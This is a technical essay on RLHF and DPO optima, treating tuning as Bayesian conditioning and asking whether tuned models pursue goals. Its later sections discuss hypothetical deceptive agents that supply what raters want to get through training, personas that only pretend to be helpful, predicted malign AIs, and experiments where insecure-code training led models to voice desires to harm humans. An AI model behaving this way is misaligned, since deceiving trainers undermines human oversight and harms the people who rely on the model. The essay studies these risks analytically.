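DPO reaches the optimum of a reward-maximization objective by supervised learning, without the model trying outputs or receiving scores. The properties of π* as a distribution therefore don't depend on trial and error, which supports Korbak and colleagues' view that RLHF's aim can be described without the words "reinforcement learning". If trial and error makes models pursue goals, the effect must lie in the path of training or in the resulting network, because the objective has the same optimum without it.

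The same fact weakens a common reason for trusting DPO, which is that it uses a classification loss. If a reward-tilted distribution is dangerous, it is still dangerous when a model learns it through a classification loss.

The derivation gives no reason to call π* a reward maximizer rather than a posterior, because both descriptions fit every tuned model and so neither explains how a particular model works. For any model π that gives each response some probability, we can define the reward as β · ln(π(y)/π0(y)), which makes Z equal to 1 and π the exact optimum. In this sense, even a model that has only learned to imitate Shakespeare is maximizing a KL-regularized reward for text that is more probable under the imitation than under π0. It is also a posterior, with π0 as the prior and a likelihood proportional to π/π0.

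This also limits what we can conclude from the DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The implicit reward compares the tuned network with a reference model. For the same tuned network, changing the reference changes the reward, and doubling β doubles it, so the reward can't be calculated from the tuned network alone. The network might contain an internal estimate of how good a response is, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

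Rafailov and colleagues use the language of both inference and reward maximization. To explain why PPO can be unstable, they draw on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as computing a posterior given that the outcome is good. They start by minimizing KL(π‖π*) and arrive at the RLHF objective with β · ln Z subtracted from the reward. Subtracting this term doesn't change the optimum, but without it the estimated gradients can vary widely from sample to sample. PPO needs a learned estimate of the term, while DPO doesn't because the term cancels.

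### Preferences that always point one way

The pushes on a pair of responses cancel only if raters sometimes disagree about which is better. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed that if every rater prefers y₁ to y₂, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly only with an infinite reward gap. The formula for π* divides that gap by β, but it stays infinite for any finite β, so y₂ gets a probability of zero.

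The loss, −ln σ(β · m), keeps falling as the margin m grows and never reaches a minimum. To predict such a preference with 99% confidence, DPO with β = 1 must multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by 99. With β = 0.1, it must multiply the ratio by about 10²⁰. A larger β therefore slows the drift, but no value of β stops it.

Preference data is often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of raters would prefer one response, three raters will all choose it about half the time. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, note that preference datasets often have only one judgment per pair, and a single judgment is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect of unanimous data on DPO with three possible responses, comparing each pair once. The first response beat both others, and the second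 beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose the first response, whatever the value of β.

In theory, RLHF has the same problem, because its reward model is trained on the same data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which makes it underfit. The rewards then stay finite, and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. On this account, the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid had been protecting the policy from data that overstate how certain the preferences are.

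Their own remedy, called IPO (identity preference optimization), replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a comparison distribution. This number can't exceed 1, so the optimum stays finite. The loss for each pair becomes

(m − 1/(2β))²

Training now moves the margin toward a fixed value and penalizes overshooting. With two responses, equal starting probabilities and unanimous raters, IPO gives the better response a probability of 62% when β = 1 and 51% when β = 10, while DPO drives it to 100% in both cases. IPO uses a different reward, but its optimum is still π0 reweighted by an exponentiated reward, so it still has the form of a posterior.

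In practice, the choice of loss seems to matter less than this suggests. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) studied a family of offline losses that includes those of DPO and IPO, using a model of 110 million parameters and a synthetic preference model as the judge. The losses produced similar curves of performance against divergence and peaked at the same divergence, though at different values of β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) likewise found that DPO, IPO and a third offline method all over-optimized, at model sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. DPO's loss does not itself limit the margins, but real training runs stop long before any margin reaches infinity.

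### Responses that no one compared

IPO does not fix another gap in the data, which is that raters may never compare some replies. Suppose that raters compare only the second and third replies in the example, but do so infinitely many times, so the 73% rate is known exactly. With β = 1, the loss requires the third reply to be 0.54 times as probable as the second, but the first reply can have any probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that infinitely many models also minimize the IPO loss if the comparisons leave out a response that the model can produce.

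Finite data make this worse. If the dataset's only comparison has the third reply beating the second, a model that gives the three replies probabilities of 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04 has a low loss, because it predicts that result with 95% probability. Yet the third reply is less probable than under the reference model, and the average reward has dropped from 0.35 to 0.09. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that if no response appears in two pairs and the model can set each response's probability freely, the loss is lowest whenever the rejected responses have zero probability and the preferred ones have any probability above zero. Some of these solutions put nearly all of the probability on text that appears nowhere in the data.

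Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a low loss bounds how often the model raises the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's above its value under the reference model. A low loss does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more probable, or even that it is more probable than the rejected one.

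Real preferences can also depart from what any reward function predicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A must add up to zero for any three responses. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C only 73% of the time, their ordering is still consistent, but no reward function reproduces all three rates, and a larger network doesn't help. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF still share an optimum in this case, a compromise among the three rates, provided that some finite reward fits the data best.

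Xu and colleagues argue that RLHF handles unseen responses better than DPO. They prove that every RLHF solution also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are not RLHF solutions. In their counterexample, the reference model π0 gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the preference data contains one comparison, between the first two. DPO may end with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, which RLHF can't produce because it reweights π0, and π0 gives the third response zero probability.

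A language model, however, gives every response some probability. In that case, any solution of DPO has an implicit reward that fits the comparisons equally well, and RLHF with that reward would return the same model. In principle, the comparisons don't determine the probabilities of unseen responses under either method. RLHF uses the scores that a trained reward network extrapolates to these responses, and applies the KL penalty to whatever the model produces, including text outside the dataset. In DPO, their probabilities shift as a side effect of training on other text. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some responses outside the dataset too high a score, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

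### When the network cannot represent the optimum

The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can go wrong without that assumption, even with unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable number θ. The responses have probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the reference model has θ = 0. Raising θ favors the first response over the third but lowers the probability of the second, which has the highest reward. If nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO fits them by raising θ. With β = 1 and no other comparisons, θ ends at 1 and the probabilities at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.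 The average reward falls from 2 to 1.85, although every label was sound.

RLHF with the true reward would move the same model the other way, to a θ of about −1 and an average reward of 2.42. RLHF maximizes the objective J, so it finds the closest available approximation to π* in reverse KL, as the last section showed. DPO instead minimizes errors in predicting preferences, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. The two procedures agree when the network can represent π* and the comparisons cover all the responses. Otherwise only RLHF is variational inference, even though DPO involves no reinforcement learning.

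### Why does online training still do better?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can only lose information that was in the comparisons, and that sampling from the language model adds no new human judgments. They prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optima if the reward models and the language models can express the same set of rewards, the network can represent the best fits, and optimization is exact. Under these conditions, training a separate reward model should give no advantage, however few comparisons there are and however little they cover.

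They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with the Pythia family of models. To isolate the effect of sampling, they used the DPO loss in both conditions. The offline runs trained on the human comparisons. For the online runs, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the current model, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o preferred each model's summary to a human-written one:

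| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online training won with the same human data, the same loss and, in the matched comparisons, the same number of steps.

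One popular explanation for the gap is that offline methods fail to keep the model near its reference. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the gap to regularization that works poorly when all the data come from another model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it fully explains the gap. In earlier work, adding an explicit reverse-KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and their own experiments used the same regularizer in both conditions. They also tested whether the extra samples simply make optimization easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate.

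Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn a good reward model from fewer comparisons than it needs to learn a good policy. Online training first finds a simple reward that fits the data, and then a model that is optimal for that reward. Offline training must choose among all models that fit the data, including many whose implicit rewards are needlessly complicated. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model selected the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the language model. Reward models that score a whole response also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did.

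The hypothesis predicts that the advantage vanishes where judging is as hard as writing, and in two such tests it did. With two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, the score went from 0.354 to 0.352. But neither test distinguishes the hypothesis from other explanations. Two-word summaries leave few possible responses for the dataset to miss, so an explanation based on coverage predicts the same result. And a reward model without access to the hidden summary will predict overlap with it poorly, so training on its scores should fail under any hypothesis.

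If Swamy and colleagues are right, trial and error affects which model a developer gets from limited data, even though it doesn't change the ideal optimum. Models trained online would tend to be optimal for simple rewards, while models trained offline would tend to be optimal for more complicated ones.

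## What does the reward count as evidence of?

Conditioning on evidence requires an event that is more probable under some hypotheses than under others. In the formula for π*, the factor exp(r(y)/β) takes the place of that event's probability. But the algebra works for any reward, including one a developer made up, so the form of the equation can't show that anyone observed anything. If tuning is conditioning in the ordinary sense, this factor must give the probability of some event.

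### The optimality variable

The evidence lower bound already relied on such an event, O. Control as inference gives O a meaning by definition. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches an optimality variable to each step of a decision problem, where O = 1 means that the step was optimal. For a single response, with β = 1,

P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y))

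Levine acknowledges that this may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" but justifies it by the posterior it produces, which here is π*.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards can't exceed zero. A reward of 1, for example, would give O = 1 a probability of 2.72. If the rewards have an upper limit, Levine suggests subtracting the maximum from all of them. This leaves π* unchanged, because adding a constant c to every reward multiplies every weight and Z by exp(c/β).

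P(O) does change, however. In the three-reply example, subtracting 2 from the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 made P(O) 0.237. Subtracting 10 instead would make it 0.00008 and leave π* unchanged. Levine also notes that leaving O out and treating exp(r) simply as a weight gives the same results.

Sometimes O has an independent meaning. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. Exponentiating this reward recovers the probability, so π* is the reference model conditioned on inoffensiveness. For rewards in general, they describe the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal. This is a weaker basis for an update because the developer adopts the assumption rather than observing it.

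For rewards fitted to human choices, we can construct a more definite event. The Bradley–Terry model extends to longer lists, where a rater picks response y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Suppose the reference model draws a response, and a rater who hasn't seen it picks a favorite from the list of all possible responses. Given that the two match, the response follows π* with β = 1. So exp(r(y)) is, up to a constant, the likelihood of a match when the model draws y. But this event never takes place, because nobody can show a rater every possible response. Raters instead compare a few pairs. Those comparisons are evidence about the reward function, but not about which response the model is about to produce, because they are equally probable whichever response that is.

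### How many times does the evidence count?

Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The likelihoods of independent observations multiply, and exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, so setting β to 0.1 counts the same evidence ten times. In the construction above, this corresponds to ten raters all independently picking the model's response.

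Suppose that π0 gives answers A and B equal probability and that 60% of raters prefer A. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With β = 1, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98% of the time. A reader commenting on *Interactions with other approaches*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, suggests that the penalties used in practice are so weak that tuning might resemble updating on a pretend dataset with 50 copies of each example. With 50 copies, B would appear about once in 640 million answers.

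In statistics, a posterior gets sharper as data accumulate. In KL-regularized tuning, its sharpness depends on β, regardless of the amount of data. Ten times as many raters would establish more precisely that 60% prefer A, but the split at β = 1 would still be 60/40. A reward model also outputs one number for a response whether it was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none, and π* uses that number without accounting for how uncertain it is.

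*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) makes this objection to control as inference in general. In its example, an agent can walk down a corridor, at a small cost per step, to a reward that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent should walk to the end once to learn which it is. But an agent that uses exponentiated rewards leaves the corridor with probability one half at every step, so the expected number of attempts it needs to reach the end grows exponentially with the corridor's length. The exponentiated reward contains no information about what the agent doesn't know. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly describes control as inference as "computation, not statistical inference".

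### Updating without a likelihood

Statisticians have a name for an update of this kind. Generalized Bayes replaces the likelihood with a loss, a score for how badly a hypothesis θ does on the data:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(−η · loss(θ))

The result is called a Gibbs posterior, and η is the learning rate. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) develops the method for cases where a statistician has a loss but no trustworthy model of how the data arose. Replacing θ with a response, the loss with −r and η with 1/β gives π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) describes the optimum of KL-regularized RLHF in these terms and calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. This is the most accurate version of the Bayesian reading because it keeps the arithmetic of Bayesian updating without claiming that an event occurred.

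Dropping that claim creates a calibration problem, because an ordinary likelihood comes with its own scale and a loss doesn't. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) therefore requires statisticians to calibrate the weight on the loss against the prior so that the posterior keeps a probabilistic meaning. A developer who picks β because the resulting model performs well has not done this. Some of the method's theoretical guarantees may also not carry over to RLHF, because they are about estimating a parameter, while RLHF puts its posterior over generated objects. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also puts a Gibbs posterior over generated examples, and explicitly claims no such guarantee for that posterior.

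*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) distinguishes a belief posterior, which is a conditional belief under a joint probability model, from a decision posterior, which is a randomized rule for choosing. A loss-based update gives a belief posterior if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. The test is whether exp(−η · loss), summed over all the data that might have been observed, gives the same total for every hypothesis.

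Applying the test to RLHF requires a list of the possible observations, which RLHF doesn't provide. The optimality variable gives the shortest possible list, O = 1 and O = 0. This list passes only because O = 0 is assigned whatever probability is left over from O = 1.

On the decision reading, the KL penalty needs a different justification. A chooser who cares only about expected reward has no reason to randomize, so a spread-out rule requires some penalty for departing from a default. McAlinn and Takanashi consider penalties that are f-divergences, a broad family that includes both KL divergences, and require that independent parts of a problem stay independent. For example, if π0 chooses a greeting and an answer independently and their rewards add up, the tuned greeting shouldn't depend on the answer. They prove that only KL(π‖π0) meets this requirement.

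This argument doesn't involve evidence, so it fits the policy reading better than the predictor reading. But the chooser in the argument is whoever selects the distribution, which can be the developer, so the argument doesn't establish whether the tuned network chooses anything.

### Probabilities of texts and beliefs about the world

A statistician's θ usually describes the world, while π* assigns probabilities to responses. Suppose π0 gives "yes" a 30% probability as the answer to whether a medicine works, and raters like hopeful answers, so "yes" gets a reward 2 units higher than "no". With β = 1, tuning raises the probability of "yes" to 76%, even though nobody has learned anything about the medicine.

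Hubinger and colleagues have a richer kind of conditioning in mind. They picture a predictive model that infers which hidden states of the world would best explain an observation. If the model conditions on someone finding buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it should conclude that the treasure was already there yesterday. But even this model can condition directly only on what its training data could record, such as a camera showing a diamond in a vault, and not on the diamond being there. Likewise, a rating is evidence that a rater approved of a text, which is different from the text being true.

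For each prompt x, the only rewards that affect the optimum of the RLHF objective, π*(y | x), are those of responses to x, so the optimum involves no inference about hidden states that carries over between prompts. By contrast, if raters approve of careful answers about medicine, a predictor reasoning about an unseen author would infer that the author is careful and expect careful answers about law too. Real networks do generalize across prompts because they use the same parameters for all of them, but Bayes' rule applied to responses doesn't determine how they generalize.

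### Matching raters or combining them with a prior

A developer might want a model to reproduce the raters' disagreement, giving answer A 60% of the time if 60% of raters prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference matching. Preference matching requires probabilities proportional to exp(r) alone, so RLHF guarantees it only if β is 1 and π0 gives every response the same probability, which no language model does. The table shows how often the tuned model gives A when 60% of raters prefer it and B is the only alternative.

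| Probability of A under π0 | Tuned model, β = 1 | Tuned model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 69% | 99% |

The paper treats these discrepancies as a bias. To a Bayesian, a prior is supposed to influence the result, and 14% is a reasonable compromise if π0 and the raters are separate sources of information. But they may not be separate. If web text has already taught the model that 60% of people favor A, asking raters counts that opinion twice, and the probability of A rises to 69%.

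When π0 strongly favors one of two responses, the other stays rare even if raters are divided. The paper calls the extreme case preference collapse. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the researchers generated two responses to each prompt. The reference model often gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by another number below 1. If so, the finding is less alarming, because two answers can express the same opinion and still differ enormously in probability. The probability of an exact text is therefore a poor guide to how often a model expresses an opinion.

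To match the raters' preferences, the researchers replaced the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y), which amounts to using a uniform prior. OPT-1.3B then wrote unnatural text, with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity is higher when the text is less predictable to the model that wrote it. Most possible strings are gibberish, and a uniform prior does nothing to exclude them. A revised method applies the bonus only to responses that are fairly probable under π0. With Llama-2-7B and β = 1, it reduced the divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. But the output became less varied, with its entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79.

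### Which conditional does a reward select?

Unlike a prompt, tuning can condition a model on any property of a response that someone can score, such as containing no violence. In principle, a reward can produce any reweighting of the texts that π0 might write. In practice, training has to sample responses that have the property. For example, we can easily check whether a response begins with the password to an encrypted file, but a model that never generates the password never receives the reward.

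Some rewards can be translated into conditionals that a person can state. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a reward that is 1 if a camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise. Maximizing it is equivalent to conditioning on a cat being in the frame, though with a finite β the model still produces some images without cats. A reward for how beautiful raters find an image can't be translated this way. The model could condition on the world being more beautiful than it appears in the training data, on the tastes of a particular rater, or on the image coming from a sycophant who wants that rater's approval.

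Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking people for the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. As in the inoffensiveness example, this gives the distribution conditioned on that property only if β is 1. Tuning then multiplies the odds of an output judged 90% likely to be safe over one judged 10% likely by 9. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3.5 billion. Where such estimates aren't available, they suggest at least keeping the reward within fixed bounds, which limits the size of the update, though the limit also depends on β. Rewards between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most 2.7 when β is 1, but by up to 22,000 when it is 0.1.

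A model could infer different things even from a well-defined property. Hubinger and colleagues point out that tuning for helpfulness might produce the conditional "This is a very helpful AI", "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" or "The following text is helpful". All three are consistent with good performance in training. Similarly, a model tuned to write positive film reviews might in effect assume that films are better or that studios pay the reviewers, and these assumptions lead to different text about the film industry.

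Bayes' rule shows why approval can't distinguish such cases. Suppose π0 is a mixture of possible authors, and a sincere helper and a pretender would write the same responses to every training prompt. Approval then multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. If the sincere helper was 20 times as probable as the pretender before tuning, it is 20 times as probable afterwards. Neither more ratings on the same prompts nor a smaller β would change that ratio. Only the prior, or prompts on which the two would behave differently, can make one more probable than the other.

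### When the prior is already a tuned model

Since π0 is usually a model that already imitates contractors' demonstrations, the posterior describes demonstrations that raters would approve of, rather than approved internet text. Hubinger and colleagues expect supervised fine-tuning to be mostly unproblematic because it resembles further pretraining. They make an exception for training on a model's own outputs, because this makes the model more likely to predict an AI rather than a human. They are also wary of data selected for high reward, because such data don't correspond to any process that simply records the world.

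The theorem about π* covers only the tuning that starts from π0. Supervised fine-tuning normally has no penalty for moving away from the base model, and it can make some answers very rare. If it reduces the probability of a type of answer from 10% to 0.001%, later tuning needs a reward advantage of about 9.2β to undo the change. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is about conditionals of the pretrained distribution, so it needs a further assumption about what the supervised stage did.

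The reference model can also change during preference tuning, as it did in Xu and colleagues' PPO runs. Each change alters how many times the same evidence counts. Because the exponents from successive stages add, a second full round with the same reward and β gives the optimum for β/2. Ten such rounds at β = 1 would turn the raters' 60% preference for A into 98%.

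## Can a conditioned model still be pursuing a goal?

The posterior π* assigns probabilities to whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time and can't change a token once it is drawn. Sampling from π* therefore requires the right probability for each next token given the tokens so far, and that probability depends on the reward still to come.

### The posterior one token at a time

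Let s be the beginning of a response. The probability that a response drawn from π* begins with s is the sum of π*(y) over all the responses y that begin that way. Each term is π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, so the sum is

π*(s) = π0(s) · E[exp(r/β) | s] / Z

where the average runs over the continuations that π0 would write after s. Now define the value of s as

V(s) = β · ln E[exp(r/β) | s]

For a complete response V is its reward, and for an empty one it is β · ln Z. To get the probability of the next token t, divide π* of the longer beginning by π* of the shorter one. Z cancels, leaving

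π*(t | s) = π0(t | s) · exp((V(s, t) − V(s))/β)

So tuning multiplies each token's reference probability by a factor that depends on how much the token raises or lowers V.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model, π0, starts with token A or token B with equal probability. B always earns a reward of 0.5. After A, the reward depends on the model's next token. π0 has a 0.1 probability of producing a token that earns 2, and any other token earns nothing.

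| First token | Average reward under π0 | E[exp(r/β)] | V | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 6.36 | 0.92 | 70% |
| B | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.50 | 30% |

B is the better start if the reference model writes the continuation. But π* favors A, because tuning also raises the probability of the rewarded second token from 10% to 86%. A tuned model that starts with A gets an average reward of 1.72. Subtracting the 0.79 penalty for changing the second token's probabilities gives 0.92, which is V(A). In general, V(s) is the highest average reward minus penalty that any model can achieve from s.

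This looks like planning, since the first token is more probable because of what the model will do next. Yet ordinary conditioning has the same form. For any event O that depends on the finished text,

P(t | s, O) = P(t | s) · P(O | s, t) / P(O | s)

A predictor that conditions on a story ending in a wedding makes an early meeting between the couple more probable, but that is no reason to think it favors weddings. When exp(r/β) is the probability of O, the formula for KL-regularized tuning is identical to the formula for conditioning on O.

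*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives the token-level form for a model that conditions on a fixed number of previous tokens, with a reward that is a sum over neighboring tokens. Even if the reference model's next-token probabilities are the same throughout a text, the tuned model's depend on how many tokens remain, though this dependence fades far from the end. The paper also studies best-of-n sampling, which draws n complete responses from π0 and keeps the highest-scoring one. If n grows fast enough, the divergence between its output distribution and π*, divided by response length, goes to zero as responses get longer. Best-of-n sampling avoids estimating V by writing out every draft, and the number of drafts is e raised to the allowed divergence, or about 22,000 for 10 nats.

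A tuned network can't discard drafts, so its weights must encode the information in V in some form. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come, but developers normally deploy the language model without it. The language model might start with A 70% of the time because it works through possible continuations first, or because training left it with a tendency to start with A and no internal estimate of what follows.

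### Optimal agents are posteriors too

The same arithmetic applies when the tokens are actions instead of words. Suppose a warehouse robot's default controller turns left or right with equal probability. After a right turn it always picks up a parcel worth 0.5, and after a left turn it picks up a parcel worth 2 one time in ten. If an engineer retrains the robot to maximize the value of its parcels minus a KL penalty with β = 0.5, the best controller turns left 70% of the time and then picks up the parcel 86% of the time. Most people would call this robot an agent that collects valuable parcels. It is also exactly the default controller conditioned on an event whose probability, given what the robot does, is proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the value of the parcels it picks up.

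Control as inference makes this into a general method for sequences of actions, with the optimality of every step as the assumed event. Planning as inference is the version in which the assumed event is reaching some goal: suppose that the robot has arrived, and infer the route it took. Levine shows that in a world without chance, exact inference of this kind is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. That bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform prior, up to a constant. (Chance complicates the equivalence, as the next section explains.)

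These ideas predate language model tuning. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) traces inference over exponentiated rewards to Emanuel Todorov's 2009 work on optimal control. Bert Kappen had used a similar exponential transformation in control problems a few years earlier. The 2020 paper also points out that the inference covers the agent's own future actions as well as its observations. In the A/B example, the model's own second token makes A worth choosing.

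Every agent that is optimal under a KL-regularized objective is a posterior, including robots that engineers build to pursue goals. So the fact that the optimum is a posterior doesn't show that the tuned model isn't pursuing a goal. Being optimal for some reward doesn't show that a model is pursuing a goal either. As the discussion of DPO showed, any model that gives every response some probability is optimal for some reward, even one that only imitates Shakespeare.

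β sets how strongly the rewards outweigh the robot's defaults. As β falls, the robot turns left more often, but it remains a conditioned default controller at every value of β. Someone might object that a real agent would always turn left, but turning right 30% of the time doesn't make the robot only half an agent.

### Predicting a character who has goals

A predictor can also end up pursuing a goal because it is predicting someone who has one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each character wants. According to the paper, a base model learns to simulate many such characters, or personas, and post-training (everything after the text-prediction stage, including preference tuning)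 refines one of them, the Assistant. Users then interact mainly with that character. The paper presents this as a common idea that it names and tests.

On this view, a training example is evidence about the Assistant. Given a prompt and a response, the model in effect infers what sort of character would respond that way. This is the richer kind of conditioning described earlier, in which an inference about an author carries over to other prompts. Marks and colleagues review several experiments that fit it:

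- Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The models then expressed desires to harm humans in unrelated conversations.
- When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same examples no longer had this effect. Supplying what a user requested is not a sign of malice.
- Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. Told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

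I think these results support the idea that tuning conditions a predictor. They support the RLHF conditioning hypothesis less strongly, because the insecure-code and Pangolin experiments trained models on fixed texts, without rewards.

 

They also don't support the conclusion that a conditioned model has no goals. If the Assistant is a character who wants to book a user's flight, a model that predicts the character well will choose steps that lead to a booking and choose different ones if the flight sells out. This is goal pursuit in the sense defined earlier. Hubinger and colleagues accept this, writing that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would. Much of their concern is therefore about which agent a model predicts. For example, asking for an excellent reasoner could lead a model to predict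 a malign AI once AIs reason better than people do.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the persona is the only source of goals. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. At the other, it works like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and adds no aims. Their evidence from inside networks favors the persona account, but not decisively. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a network's internal activity into separate features, and autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the post-trained model. Some features are active when people in the training texts are secretive or sycophantic, and switching these features on makes the Assistant behave the same way. This shows that the tuned network reuses parts that the base model had for representing people, but it could be reusing them either to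 simulate a character or to choose its own outputs.

Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the work, also asks whether longer and more intensive post-training might make models less like personas, since models learn personas by predicting text. Developers substantially increased the scale of post-training during 2025, and Anthropic expects further increases.

### How tuning could replace the predictor

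Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways RLHF could turn a predictor into an agent. The two ways differ in how much the final network depends on the path training takes.

A base model needs machinery for predicting how people pursue their aims. If the path training takes matters a great deal, the danger is that tuning will repurpose this machinery. Suppose developers tune the model to be helpful. At first the network predicts a very helpful agent in full. But the reward requires only the part of the prediction that works out what would be helpful, so training might discard the rest and connect that part directly to the output. The network would then choose its own outputs with the optimization process it once used to predict the agent's.

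If the route training takes matters little, and training tends toward the simplest network that scores well, the danger comes from how much information it takes to store the condition. A prompted model gets its condition from the prompt, but a tuned model has to store it in its weights, and "respond as the right sort of helpful agent would" may take a lot of information to specify. An agent with some simple goal of its own, which works out what the raters want and supplies it in order to get through training, might take less. Hubinger and colleagues think this argument is weaker for base models, because the goal of predicting text is very simple once a network has a good model of the world. They also expect reinforcement learning to make it more useful for a network to represent its own situation, which a deceptive agent would need to do.

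They consider the conditioning hypothesis much more likely if the result of training depends on the path it takes, because tuning starts from a model that already predicts. In that case, developers can also preserve the network's general ability to predict by mixing ordinary text into the tuning data or adding a KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues did both with InstructGPT, for other reasons. Mixing in text tests prediction more broadly than the penalty, which compares the tuned and original models only on responses to the tuning prompts.

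Neither story comes with an experiment, and the second depends on comparing the complexity of goals inside a network, which nobody knows how to measure. They do show that a network can stop being a predictor and still match π*, since both kinds of agent could produce the posterior's outputs on every training prompt.

### Is conditioning safer than RLHF?

Developers can also condition a model on approval without reinforcement learning. They collect texts with human ratings, put each rating in front of its text, and train the model to predict the combined sequence token by token. When prompted with a high rating, the model writes the kind of text that people rate highly. The technique comes from decision transformers, which predict actions from the reward that follows them.

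Some alignment researchers, including Charlie Steiner, think that RLHF and conditioning on ratings produce different kinds of systems. In their view, RLHF trains an agent that acts in a space of texts rather than the physical world. It learns to prefer some texts and picks words that steer toward them. The rating-conditioned model instead learns what texts with each rating are like, and so keeps more of their variety. Its users can also ask for a good rating that people regularly achieve, which leaves less room for exploiting the raters' biases than asking for the maximum. It usually performs worse, though, because learning the whole distribution is harder. Hubinger and colleagues see the same advantage in choosing the level of reward, but also a danger that a careless user asks for a level far above anything in the data.

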